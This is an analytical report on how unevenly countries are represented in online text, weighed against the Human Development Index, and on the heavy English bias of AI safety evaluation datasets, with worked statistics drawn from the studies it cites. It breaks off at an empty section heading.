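# Uneven National Representation in Social-Media Text and the Language Coverage of AI Safety Evaluations

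## What is being compared, and why would national development matter?

AI safety evaluations test whether a language model gives harmful answers. A tester sends the model a fixed set of requests, many of which it should refuse, and counts how often it complies. Most of this work is in English. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, describe safety efforts as centred on English or on a single language at a time. The online text that models learn from is also uneven, since some countries produce much more of it per person than others. One imbalance may cause the other, and people in poorer countries may get less safe models as a result, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

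Suppose a developer sends its model 500 harmful requests in English and gets harmful answers to 10. The developer considers this good enough and releases the model. A woman in Kano, a large city in northern Nigeria, then starts using it in Hausa, which tens of millions of people in the region speak. How much can she learn from the English test about the model's safety in Hausa?

From the English test, she can learn how the model handled 500 requests and, with some statistical care, how it would probably handle similar requests in English. To learn anything about Hausa, she has to assume that whatever made the model refuse in English also works in Hausa. She also has to assume that the 500 requests resemble the dangers around her, although their writer may never have heard of the scams or ethnic insults that people in Kano would recognise at once. Both assume transfer, meaning that a result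 measured in one language or population also holds in another. These assumptions may be right, but an English test cannot establish that. Models can use much of what they learn in English when they work in other languages, and refusing harmful requests could be part of that.

### The Human Development Index

The usual yardstick for a country's development is the Human Development Index (HDI), a score from 0 to 1 that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calculates from life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Each measure first goes onto a common scale, according to how far the country has come between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum:

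index = (country's value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* lists the end points, which appear in the table below. Schooling has two measures, the years a child starting school can expect to receive and the years adults have had on average, and the education index is the plain average of the two. Income enters as a logarithm, because an extra thousand dollars changes a poor person's life more than a rich person's. The HDI is then the geometric mean of the three indices, the cube root of their product:

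HDI = (health index × education index × income index)^(1/3)

Nigeria's figures for 2023 come from UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025).

| Measure | Nigeria | Minimum and maximum | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 54.5 years | 20 and 85 | 0.531 |
| Expected schooling | 10.5 years | 0 and 18 | 0.583 |
| Mean schooling | 7.6 years | 0 and 15 | 0.507 |
| Income per person (2021 international dollars) | $5,569 | $100 and $75,000 | 0.607 |

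The two schooling figures average 0.545. The cube root of 0.531 × 0.545 × 0.607 is 0.560, which matches the value in UNDP's table. UNDP ranks Nigeria 164th of 193 countries and territories.

The HDI is a geometric mean of three indices, so it is lower than a plain average when the indices are uneven. The difference is small for Nigeria, whose indices are close together. South Sudan has a health index of 0.58 but an income index of 0.29, and its HDI is 0.388, compared with a plain average of 0.405.

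UNDP sorts countries by Human Development Index (HDI) into four bands: very high (0.800 and above), high (0.700 to 0.799), medium (0.550 to 0.699) and low (below 0.550). "Lower-HDI" populations are those of countries in the medium and low bands. Nigeria is in the medium band, 0.010 above its lower limit.

The HDI formula does not include internet use, but it can be expected to relate indirectly to online text because people who write online need to be literate, have the use of a device and pay for data. Adults in the low band average 4.0 years of schooling and income per person is $3,007, compared with 12.5 years and $53,014 in the very high band. Life expectancy, which carries a third of the weight, has much less to do with writing. If Nigerians lived as long as Ghanaians (65.5 years) and nothing else changed, Nigeria's HDI would rise to 0.614 and the country would climb about fourteen places,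 but Nigerians would have no more schooling or money to write online with. The HDI is therefore a fairly rough predictor of online text, even if development matters a great deal.

The bands are also cruder than the scores. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), released on 1 December with values for 2025, found that the world's HDI had risen by only 0.001 in a year. Few countries change band at that pace, but India did. Its score rose from 0.699 to 0.700, according to *India’s Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026), an account of the new table by the Indian news site Makhana Mornings. Hindustan Times' *India enters high human development category of UNDP for first time* (2026), citing a UNDP statement, reported that this moved India into the high band after almost two decades in the medium one. The lower-HDI group has therefore lost the world's most populous country.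 Any comparison of "lower-HDI countries" with the rest depends heavily on which edition of the report it uses, and earlier comparisons will generally have included India in that group.

A national score also averages over regions that may have little in common. Abu-bashal (2026), in *BM*, a dispatch for Turkey's Anadolu news agency, reported that, by the UN's latest figures, 113 million Nigerians, 48.7% of the population, live in poverty as measured by health, education and living standards, and that they are concentrated in the north. The woman in Kano probably lives among people with less schooling and income than Nigeria's score of 0.560 suggests. Global Data Lab's *Subnational HDI version archive* lists a May 2026 release with scores for 1,805 regions in 188 countries, but studies of language technology that use whole countries lose that detail.

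### Corpora and resource level

A corpus is a large collection of text used to train, study or test a language system. The two kinds that matter most for this comparison, web crawls and social-media collections, are built differently.

A web crawl begins with a list of addresses. A program downloads each page and follows its links to more pages, eventually covering billions. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, runs such crawls regularly and makes the archive freely available, and many developers of language models use it. Software then guesses the language of each page. Before training, developers usually remove duplicates, menus, advertising and text that fails a quality test. Each of these steps can treat languages differently. A language identifier trained on little Hausa will mislabel more of it, and a quality filter designed for English may discard good text in another language.

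Researchers build social-media collections by asking a platform's data service for posts that contain certain words or come from certain accounts, or by sampling all public posts. To identify a post's country, they use coordinates that the phone attached to the post or the place that the user entered in a profile. Few posts carry coordinates, so national counts rely either on a small minority of posts or on guesswork. The collections also exclude private messages, so they underestimate how much people write in countries where they mostly write to each other in closed chat groups.

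A crawl gives the amount of text per language, while a social-media collection can give it per country. The HDI is calculated for countries, but safety evaluation sets are nearly always organised by language, so relating national development to safety testing requires matching countries to languages.

Researchers call the amount of material available in a language its resource level. The term is loose, but a common convention calls a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026), an audit of safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French, traces this rule to a 2023 paper by Lai and colleagues, from which two later studies of multilingual safety adopted it. The rule is attractive because anyone can check it. But it measures a share of all text, so a language can gain text every year and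 still fall below the threshold if English grows faster. It also ignores the number of speakers. Icelandic falls below the threshold because there are so few Icelanders, even though Iceland has the highest HDI in UNDP's 2025 table.

Whether Swahili counts as low-resource depends on the definition. By the 0.1% rule it does, as does Hausa. Onuoha and colleagues treat Swahili as mid-resource, as do some of the datasets they examined, because it is one of Africa's largest languages and developers can find more ready-made datasets for it than for Hausa. The first classification reflects how much raw text a model may have been trained on, and the second reflects what data developers can get to train or test for safety. The difference matters for the argument that development shapes safety through data. If Swahili is "low" by one measure and "mid" by the other, then the amount of safety data does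 not track the amount of raw text, at least for that language.

### Safety evaluation sets and the unsafe-response rate

A safety evaluation set is a fixed collection of prompts or labelled texts. Some sets test whether a model can recognise harmful content, using texts that people have labelled, for example as "hateful" or "neutral". Others test what the model produces, mainly using requests it should refuse, such as requests for instructions on self-harm or for a post that incites violence against a minority. Many of these sets include jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the model into answering. Each set has a harm taxonomy, a list of the categories it covers. Onuoha and colleagues use six: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation.

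The list limits what a result can show. A third kind of test, which Onuoha and colleagues leave out of their main analysis, covers models that use software tools on a user's behalf. It checks whether someone can use these models for fraud or make them leak private data. An international testing exercise has run such a test in Swahili. A good result there would be useful, but it would not show whether the same model writes hate speech in Swahili on request.

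For sets of harmful requests, the usual summary figure is the unsafe-response rate:

unsafe-response rate = number of harmful answers / number of harmful requests

In the example this is 10 / 500, or 2%. If the 500 requests are a fair sample of a larger population of English requests, the true rate for that population probably lies between about 1.1% and 3.6% (a 95% confidence interval). This interval accounts only for sampling error among English requests. The rate in Hausa could be 2% or 40%, and adding more English requests would narrow the interval without accounting for that uncertainty.

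The rate also depends on who decides which answers are harmful, which can be a person or another language model (a judge model). Garbled or irrelevant answers normally count as not harmful, so a model that barely understands Hausa could score very well in Hausa, and its score could get worse as its Hausa improves. The rate doesn't measure the opposite error, over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, so a useless model that refused everything would have an unsafe-response rate of zero.

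### The argument in four links

With these terms in place, the reasoning from national development to safety is as follows:

1. Lower-HDI countries produce less online text per person.
2. Safety evaluation sets inherit that imbalance, so that languages with little online text also have few safety tests, or poor ones.
3. Models behave less safely where the sets are thin.
4. The people affected are therefore those in lower-HDI countries.

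Much of this already appears in the literature, though it is seldom set out step by step. Peppin and colleagues argue that the material available in a language reflects past access to technology more than the number of speakers, and that the shortage extends to data for safety testing. In *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, Song, Cho and colleagues (2026), staff of the Korea AI Safety Institute and UNDP, connect the problem directly to human development. They add that a model has to understand a language reasonably well before a safety prompt in it measures anything, so scarce data might prevent testing altogether.

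Each link can fail while the others hold. Even when all of them hold in a loose statistical sense, the conclusion may not follow. Suppose that across countries the HDI correlates with text volume at 0.7, and text volume correlates with the number of safety prompts at 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. Both are strong correlations by the standards of social science. The lowest correlation they allow between the HDI and safety prompts is

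0.7 × 0.7 − √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02

which is to say none at all. The part of text volume that goes with development need not be the part that goes with safety testing, which could depend on, for example, the size of the market. So the end-to-end relationship needs measuring too.

How closely text volume follows the HDI has to be measured, and the answer could differ between the open web and social media. People in a country with cheap mobile data and a young population may write far more than the country's HDI would suggest.

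Safety sets need not share the web's language imbalance, because people write them deliberately rather than collecting whatever is online. A small team with a modest budget could write a few hundred prompts in Hausa, however little Hausa there is on the web. If safety sets turn out to be as lopsided as the web, that is partly because of choices about money and attention, and the imbalance would be easier to correct than the web's.

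The step from thin evaluation sets to unsafe behaviour most needs a mechanism, because a missing measurement does not itself make a model dangerous. The two are linked if developers mainly fix the faults they can measure, or if the shortage of text that leaves a language without tests also leaves it without safety training. But refusals learned in English may carry over well enough on their own, in which case a Hausa speaker would be about as safe as an English speaker, without test results to show it.

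Finally, languages do not correspond exactly to countries. English is Nigeria's official language, and the woman in Kano may well type in English or mix English and Hausa in one message. Many speakers of low-resource languages also live in rich countries, including the refugees and migrants Song and colleagues discuss, who use AI translation for healthcare, legal and employment matters. A safety gap between languages could therefore affect many people outside lower-HDI countries and not affect many people within them. The woman in Kano may also use English and still face risks that the English test missed because its writers had other places in mind. Her country would then matter for reasons unrelated to the amount of Hausa online.

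## How closely does the volume of online text follow national development?

Researchers have compared countries' online text with their wealth since the early years of Twitter (now X). For *The Twitter of Babel*, Mocanu, Baronchelli and colleagues (2012) collected about 380 million tweets with GPS coordinates, written by 6 million users in 191 countries between October 2010 and May 2012. Countries with higher gross domestic product (GDP) per head tended to have more Twitter users per head. The researchers describe the correlation as clear but do not report its strength in the text. Countries on the same continent also clustered together, which suggests that culture matters as well as income.

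Another of their results bears on where the differences come from. The amount of text per person is a product of three things:

text per head = (users / population) × (posts per user) × (words per post)

Mocanu and colleagues plotted how many tweets users send in a day and found nearly the same curve for every country and language. This suggests that users in poor countries post about as much as users in rich ones, and that poor countries produce less text because they have fewer users.

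The link with income is much weaker among fairly rich countries. In *Tweets on the road*, Lenormand, Tugores and colleagues (2014) found no clear correlation between GDP per head and the share of people tweeting, using 5.2 million geotagged tweets (tweets with a location attached) from 39 European countries. They note that this doesn't contradict the worldwide pattern, which depends on differences between continents. In the earlier data, the Netherlands had 6.34 users per 1,000 people and France had 0.85, a sevenfold gap that income can't explain.

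*Measuring Global Multi-Scale Place Connectivity using Geotagged Social Media Data* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2021) provides newer counts. The paper is about travel between places, but it also lists users and tweets by country for 1.4 billion geotagged tweets from 2019. The table below divides these counts by rounded UN population estimates for that year. The bands are from UNDP's 2025 table, before India moved up.

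| Country | HDI band | Population (millions) | Users per 1,000 people | Tweets per 1,000 people | Tweets per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Very high | 68 | 17.2 | 1,040 | 60 |
| United States | Very high | 329 | 14.3 | 1,180 | 82 |
| Japan | Very high | 127 | 8.6 | 670 | 78 |
| Germany | Very high | 84 | 3.3 | 120 | 36 |
| Brazil | High | 211 | 6.1 | 1,020 | 168 |
| South Africa | High | 59 | 3.1 | 300 | 98 |
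| Indonesia | High | 271 | 2.9 | 150 | 50 |
| Nigeria | Medium | 201 | 1.1 | 100 | 91 |
| India | Medium | 1,366 | 0.6 | 25 | 39 |

The two medium-band countries have the fewest users per head, as the development argument predicts. The number of tweets per head follows development less closely. Nigeria produced almost as many geotagged tweets per head as Germany because its few users posted two and a half times as often as Germany's, and Brazil nearly matched the United States. Posts per user therefore differ more between countries than the 2012 curves suggest, perhaps because those curves cover single days, while a yearly count also depends on how many days people post. These nine countries were picked from a longer list, so they can't be used to estimate a correlation, but they do show how much a single country can differ from what its HDI would predict.

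### The HDI itself, and access to the internet

Nearly all of this research uses GDP, but Sohail, Khan and Alam (2021) use the Human Development Index (HDI) in *An Analysis of Twitter Users From The Perspective of Their Behavior*. They collected about 87 million tweets over 23 days and identified countries from the locations users had typed into their profiles, which left about 50 million usable tweets. They then compared HDI rank with rank by number of tweets for 20 countries in each of the four HDI bands. They report rank correlations of 0.88 for the low band and at least 0.94 for the others, and conclude that a country's tweets are "highly related" to its human development.

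Those numbers are much weaker evidence than they look. The usual formula for a rank correlation, where d is the difference between a country's two ranks and n is the number of countries, is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Sohail and colleagues use a modified version of Spearman's rank correlation formula, meant for lists with gaps, which leaves out the usual factor of 6. If two lists rank the same 20 countries from 1 to 20 and one reverses the other, the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 2,660. The usual formula then gives −1, while the modified one gives 1 − 2,660/7,980, or 0.67. Two unrelated lists score 0.83 on average with the modified formula instead of zero. Assuming again that both lists rank the same countries without gaps, scores of 0.88 and 0.94 convert to about 0.31 and 0.65 on the usual scale.

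The design also ranks countries by total tweets, which favors those with large populations. And it compares countries within each band, so it can't show whether low-HDI countries as a group tweet less than very-high-HDI ones. The raw counts suggest they might, since 123 countries contributed fewer than 5,000 tweets each. But Nigeria, with about five times Canada's population, was in the same volume group as Canada.

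Official figures on internet use are better than the evidence on text. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimated in November that 76% of the world's population is online. According to ITU (2026), the share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. These income groups overlap heavily with HDI bands but are not identical to them. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gave a figure of 36% for Africa, which predates the agency's latest revision.

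If everyone online wrote the same amount, high-income countries would produce about three times as much text per head as low-income ones, because a larger share of their people are online. But people who are online don't have equal means to write. According to the ITU, average mobile data traffic per subscription is 20 GB a month in high-income countries and 3.4 GB in low-income ones. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income. The sixfold difference in traffic is probably larger than the difference in writing, since much of the traffic must be video and text needs very little data.

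### Web pages against tweets

The fullest comparison of text volume with population is by Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*. They built one corpus of 16.65 billion words from web pages that Common Crawl archived between 2014 and 2017, and another of 4.14 billion words of tweets from May 2017 to early 2019. They assigned each web page to a country by its top-level domain, so a page under .ca counts as Canadian. They collected tweets from within 50 km of 10,000 cities and dropped any under 50 characters because their software couldn't reliably identify the language of such short texts.

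They then correlated the number of words from each country with three versions of its population: the raw count, weighted by internet access, and weighted by GDP per head.

| | Raw population | Weighted by internet access | Weighted by GDP per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web words | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Twitter words | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

A country's population is a poor predictor of how much text it produces in either corpus. Weighting population by GDP improves the prediction considerably for Twitter but worsens it for the web, where internet access is the better weight. Even the highest correlation, 0.60, leaves 64% of the variation in Twitter volume unexplained (1 − 0.60²).

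All three columns contain population, so some of the 0.60 comes simply from big countries writing more. A partial correlation removes that part. Raw population correlates at 0.57 with GDP-weighted population, so for Twitter the sum is

(0.60 − 0.39 × 0.57) / √((1 − 0.39²)(1 − 0.57²)) = 0.378 / 0.757 = 0.50

The same calculation for the web gives 0.08. For internet-weighted population, which correlates at 0.83 with the raw count, the results are 0.19 for Twitter and 0.32 for the web. So among countries of similar size, wealth is associated with more tweets but only very weakly with more web text, at least as Dunn and Adams counted it.

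The two corpora correlate at only 0.05, so the amount of web text a country has is practically useless for predicting how many words of tweets it has. Dunn and Adams take this as a strong sign that the web and Twitter represent different populations, and they think their collection methods are unlikely to be the cause. They suggest that Twitter users are wealthier than the people who write web pages, or that they look wealthier because the tweets were collected around cities.

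Dunn and Adams left out .com addresses, which carry no country information, and American sites rarely use .us. The United States, the world's largest economy, is therefore almost missing from the web corpus, though it contributes heavily to the Twitter corpus. That must lower the web corpus's correlations with both GDP and the Twitter corpus. It is hard to say how much of the 0.05 is due to this one country without recalculating, but it would be surprising if the figure were unaffected.

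### Representation ratios

A representation ratio is a population's share of a corpus divided by its share of world population, so a ratio of 1 means the population is represented proportionally. Sub-Saharan Africa, which Dunn and Adams count separately from southern Africa, had 10.1% of the world's people and 2.6% of the words in the web corpus, a ratio of 2.6 / 10.1 = 0.26. The table gives the ratios for most of their regions.

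| Region | Share of population | Share of web words | Share of Twitter words | Web ratio | Twitter ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 8.0% | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| North Africa | 3.4% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10.1% | 2.6% | 6.1% | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Southern Africa | 1.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.40 | 2.1 |
| East Asia | 22.3% | 13.2% | 2.3% | 0.59 | 0.10 |
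| Southeast Asia | 8.4% | 12.1% | 5.9% | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| South America (without Brazil) | 2.9% | 7.0% | 9.7% | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 8.5% | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| Russia | 2.0% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 19.9% | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 7.8% | 11.4 | 3.3 |

The web corpus has 2.3 words per person worldwide. Sub-Saharan Africa has 0.6 and Western Europe 5.8, a tenfold difference. On Twitter, the difference between these regions is about sixfold. South Asia ranks below sub-Saharan Africa in both corpora, although sub-Saharan Africa is less developed by most measures.

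Some of the web ratios are artefacts of counting by domain. The count misses .com sites, so North America's ratio of 0.29 understates how much of the web its people write. On Twitter, where location doesn't depend on web addresses, the region's ratio is 1.8.

Estonia shows the opposite error. Its organisations use .ee for nearly everything, and its share of the web corpus is 2.9 percentage points above its share of world population. Estonia has only about 1.3 million people, so its web share is around 165 times its population share. The corpus probably overstates the rest of Eastern Europe too, though by less, because countries that use their own domains gain share when .com sites are left out of the total. Eastern Europe's Twitter ratio of 3.3 is more believable than its web ratio of 11.4. A few countries are missing from the corpus altogether, such as Libya, because other users have taken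 over its .ly domain.

Russia's web ratio of 0.30 is harder to explain, since Russian sites commonly use .ru. Russian is the third most common language in the web corpus, with 8.1% of the words, but Russia's own domain supplies only 0.6%, so more than nine-tenths of the Russian text must have come from other countries' domains. The amount of Russian text is therefore a very poor measure of how well the corpus represents Russia.

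East Asia's Twitter ratio of 0.10 reflects politics more than development. Twitter isn't available in China, where most of the region's people live. The 50-character minimum probably also removed many Japanese tweets, because Japanese writing fits more meaning into each character.

The ratios for South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa look more reliable, since both regions are heavily underrepresented in two corpora with different faults. India accounts for most of South Asia's shortfall. Its share of the web corpus is 17.3 percentage points below its share of population, out of 20.6 points for the region, and on Twitter it accounts for 14.2 of 15.3 points. Now that India is in the high HDI band, its shortfall no longer counts towards the lower-HDI group, which makes the link between development and text look weaker.

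Development also poorly explains South America's Twitter ratio, which is nearly the same as Western Europe's even though South American countries are on the whole much poorer.

### Who is missing inside a country

A ratio near 1 would still not make a corpus representative, because the people who write may have little in common with the rest of the country. For the woman in Kano to appear in Dunn and Adams's Twitter corpus, she would have to be online, use Twitter, post publicly, attach her location and write at least 50 characters. Most people don't meet all of these conditions. Li and colleagues counted about 219,000 users with geotagged tweets in Nigeria in 2019, or about one for every 900 people, compared with one for every 70 in the United States.

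Limiting a dataset to geotagged tweets excludes nearly all tweets. About 1% of tweets in the 2012 data carried GPS coordinates, and *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter* (Huang and Carley, 2019) found that 2.31% of 41 billion tweets had a location of any kind. The study drew a random sample of about 20 million users and downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets from each, which allowed it to compare people who geotag with people who don't. The share of users who had ever geotagged a tweet was 2.9% among those who write mainly in Korean and 42% among those who write mainly in Indonesian.

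The last column below uses their counts to show how much geotagging distorts the mix of languages. It gives each language's share of geotagged tweets divided by its share of all tweets.

| Language | Share of all tweets | Share of geotagged tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 19.3% | 5.4% | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 7.5% | 2.3% | 0.31 |
| English | 35.5% | 45.5% | 1.3 |
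| Indonesian | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| Portuguese | 6.0% | 11.2% | 1.9 |
| Turkish | 1.7% | 3.4% | 2.0 |

Japanese drops from almost a fifth of tweets to about a twentieth when only geotagged tweets are counted. Japanese and Korean lose the largest shares, even though Japan and South Korea are among the most developed countries. Dunn and Adams had instead expected poorer countries to geotag less, which would be plausible because fewer people there have good phones. Geotagged counts may therefore understate the real link between development and tweeting in some places and overstate it in others. German tweets carry locations about as often as the average, so Germany's low count in 2019 seems to reflect how little Germans used Twitter.

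Huang and Carley suggest that researchers could correct for this by weighting tweets according to how often people geotag in each language. That would help with the totals, but it assumes that Koreans who geotag resemble Koreans who don't. The profile locations that Sohail and colleagues used are also biased. Users who name a recognisable place in their profile are more likely to geotag, and some of the other users list fictional places such as Gotham City.

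The collections also come mostly from cities. Dunn and Adams searched only around cities, and 79% of the geotagged tweets from 2019 had a city as their location. Worldwide, 82% of people in cities are online, compared with 63% in rural areas. Many lower-HDI countries are mostly rural, so a city-based sample misses more of their population, and probably the poorer part.

Some of the writers don't live in the country. Mocanu and colleagues found that the share of foreign languages in France, Italy and Spain rose every summer as tourists arrived. In Catalonia, 15.2% of users tweeted in English, which fewer than 0.01% of residents normally speak according to official figures. Tourists can't account for all of that, because locals also switch to English to reach more readers. The same uncertainty affects southern Africa, whose Twitter ratio of 2.1 is higher than North America's. Dunn and Adams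 note that many African countries have more tweets than their populations would predict, but can't tell from their data whether locals or visitors wrote them.

The language people choose to write in also obscures who they are. English makes up 37% of the words in Dunn and Adams's Twitter corpus and Spanish 19%, and both are so widespread that a text written in either reveals little about its author. In Montreal, Twitter users writing in English outnumbered those writing in French by 2.4 to 1, while the census found that people who mostly speak French at home outnumbered those who mostly speak English by 3.1 to 1. The Twitter sample did not cover the whole metropolitan area, which may explain part of the reversal.

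India is a more extreme case because its text is scarce for its population and very little of it is in the languages most Indians speak at home. Sohail and colleagues found that in the ten countries with the most tweets, people mostly wrote in their own national languages, except in India, where only 2.5% of tweets were in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or other Indian languages.

Twitter reflects a country's languages better than the web does. Dunn and Adams checked whether languages spoken by at least 5% of a country's people also made up at least 5% of its text, and fewer languages fell short on Twitter than on the web. Worldwide, though, only 97 languages had at least 100,000 words on Twitter, compared with 205 on the web.

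### Volume and representativeness

Collecting more data does not correct a skewed sample. Suppose a tenth of a country's people tweet, and 60% of them are content with their lives, compared with 40% of everyone else. The true figure for the country is 42%. A researcher who collects ten thousand tweets will get an estimate of about 60%, and collecting ten billion will make that estimate more precise but still wrong.

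*The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (Iacus, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial test of how serious this is in practice. The index is built from a Harvard archive of about 10 billion geotagged tweets. A small language model judges whether each tweet expresses any of several dozen themes, such as happiness, loneliness or religious belief, and rates each theme it finds as low, medium or high, which count as −1, 0.5 and 1. A place's score for a theme is the average over the tweets that mention it. The happiness score therefore measures how people talk about happiness when they tweet about it, not how many people are happy.

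In *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (November 2026), Iacus, Porro and Qi compared an international version of the index with two large surveys. The World Values Survey covers people's beliefs and satisfaction with life in many countries, and the European Social Survey includes questions about health. Researchers choose respondents for such surveys by a sampling plan and weight the answers to approximate the whole population. The comparison with the World Values Survey covered 30 countries and used about 277 million tweets.

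For each subject, the researchers combined several tweet indicators into one factor and several survey questions into another, then estimated how closely the two factors agreed across countries. The table gives the results when each country counts once.

| Subject | Survey | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental and subjective well-being | World Values Survey | 0.25 | −0.08 to 0.58 |
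| Physical health problems | European Social Survey | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| Religion | World Values Survey | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.77 |

The tweet indicators for mental well-being agreed with each other almost perfectly. Countries with happier tweets also had less depressed and less anxious ones, and each measure correlated with the common factor at 0.98 or more in absolute value. Yet the factor barely agreed with what people told interviewers, and the data are compatible with no agreement at all. A researcher with only the tweets would have seen consistent indicators and no sign of this mismatch.

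The correlation for physical health fell to 0.23 when Iacus and colleagues treated each year in each country as a separate observation. Only the religion result was stable, staying between 0.55 and 0.65 no matter which country they left out.

It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from unrepresentative users. The tweet factor for well-being includes depression and anxiety, while the survey factor includes people's sense of control over their lives, so the two would differ somewhat even if everyone in the country tweeted. People also write for an audience on Twitter, and the model may misread sarcasm or make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Iacus and colleagues list all of these as limitations, along with differences between Twitter users and the general population in age, education, income and place of residence. The low correlation for well-being shows that even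 hundreds of millions of tweets will not reproduce a national survey through volume alone, but because of these other problems it does not measure selection bias. The tweets matched the survey more closely on religion, perhaps because the two were about more nearly the same thing.

### Newer measurements

Most of the evidence on volume predates 2020, and it concerns GDP much more often than the HDI. Income is one of the three parts of the HDI, so results for GDP carry over to some extent, but a correlation with GDP does not establish a correlation with human development. The Twitter evidence will be hard to update because the Harvard archive stops on 12 July 2023, when Twitter ended academic researchers' access.

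Newer studies look mostly at collections of captioned images, which developers use to train and test models that handle pictures. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (October 2026) compares each country's share of the material in five such collections with its share of GDP and finds that GDP share accounts for 61% of the variation on average.

*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) counts how often the captions in large web collections name each country. The counts correlate with total GDP at 0.84 in one English collection and 0.81 in another. They correlate much more weakly with population (0.32), the number of internet users (0.35) and GDP per head (0.27).

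The last of these correlations compares a total, the number of mentions, with a rate, GDP per head. It therefore may not count against the development argument, even though GDP per head is closer to the HDI than total GDP is. Norway is very rich per head but has few people, so captions will name it less often than India even if they name it far more often per inhabitant. If mentions rise in proportion to total GDP, then mentions per person rise in proportion to GDP per person, and the development argument depends on that second relationship. The published correlations don't establish that mentions are proportional to GDP. A direct test would divide both mentions and GDP by population before comparing them.

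Captions also differ from tweets as evidence, because a travel company in London can write thousands of captions about Kenya without any Kenyan taking part. The caption studies therefore measure how often people write about a country more than how much its own people write.

Comparing the amount of text in each language with the development of the places where people speak it would answer the question more directly. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) brings together the data for this comparison, including Common Crawl volume and HDI scores for regions within countries.

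## Which languages do safety evaluation sets cover?

English made up 37% of the words in Dunn and Adams's Twitter corpus, but research on AI safety leans towards English much more heavily. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) surveyed papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. They searched abstracts from 2020 to 2024 for "safe" and "safety", found nearly 300 papers, and discarded the 28% that were unrelated to language model safety. They then recorded by hand which languages each remaining paper studied.

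| Year | English-only papers | All other papers | Difference | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues conclude that the language gap is widening. It has widened in the number of papers, since the yearly surplus of English-only papers over others rose from 5 to 83. But the English-only share has no clear trend, and both groups grew more than fourfold between 2023 and 2024. The early years have too few papers for their percentages to be reliable.

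Chinese has the second most papers, about a tenth as many as English. Most other languages appear only in large multilingual comparisons. Afrikaans, for example, appears in a single paper, which covers about 30 languages and can't examine any of them in much depth. Work on privacy and policy is almost entirely in English.

Yong and colleagues found that 50.6% of the English-only papers never name the language they studied, and had to work it out from the data. Every paper that studied another language, or several, names them. A reader of the unlabelled papers could easily mistake a finding about English for one about language models in general.

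Yong and colleagues chose these conferences because they cover the widest range of languages, so the sample probably makes the field look more diverse than it is. The keyword search may have the opposite effect, because it misses papers on hate speech or abusive language that never use the word "safety", including some work on smaller languages. The number of papers is also only a rough guide to the number of evaluation sets, since a paper may introduce several or none.

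### Counting the sets themselves

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 openly available text datasets for safety, released between June 2018 and 17 December 2024, and found that 113 were only in English. Later papers often repeat this figure. The reviewers decided against a keyword search because many relevant datasets never mention safety. They put a first list of 44 on a website, collected 51 more from researchers who responded on Twitter and Reddit, and found the last 49 by following references.

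Of the 144 datasets on the list, 113 (78.5%) are only in English, 10 are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one single-language dataset each. The other 16 combine English with at least one more language, so 129 include English. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its makers translated the test cases automatically from English. The other 143 together cover 31 languages.

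The count includes some datasets made for training models. Röttger and colleagues class 112 of the 144 datasets as intended only for evaluation, so the 78.5% figure describes safety datasets in general.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) provides a newer count: of 195 safety benchmarks (evaluation sets that researchers publish for others to use) released between 2018 and 2026, 165, or 85%, are only in English. This catalogue and Röttger and colleagues' differ in what they include, so the gap between 85% and the earlier 78.5% is weak evidence that the English share rose. The catalogues also differ on whether the field grew in 2024. Röttger and colleagues found 43 datasets from 2023 and 59 from 2024, while Solanke found a peak of 57 in 2023 and an 18% fall the next year. Both put the English share at roughly four-fifths or more.

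These counts don't support the simple claim that safety sets inherit the imbalance of online text. Spanish was second only to English in Dunn and Adams's Twitter corpus, yet Röttger and colleagues list no Spanish-only dataset. They list one in Swedish, which has about ten million speakers, and ten in Chinese, although Twitter isn't available in China.

Where researchers work seems to explain more. The five universities and non-profit organisations with the most datasets in the catalogue are all American, led by Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI with 15 each. People write tests in the languages they work in, and a few active groups in one country can change the count considerably.

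### The languages beyond English

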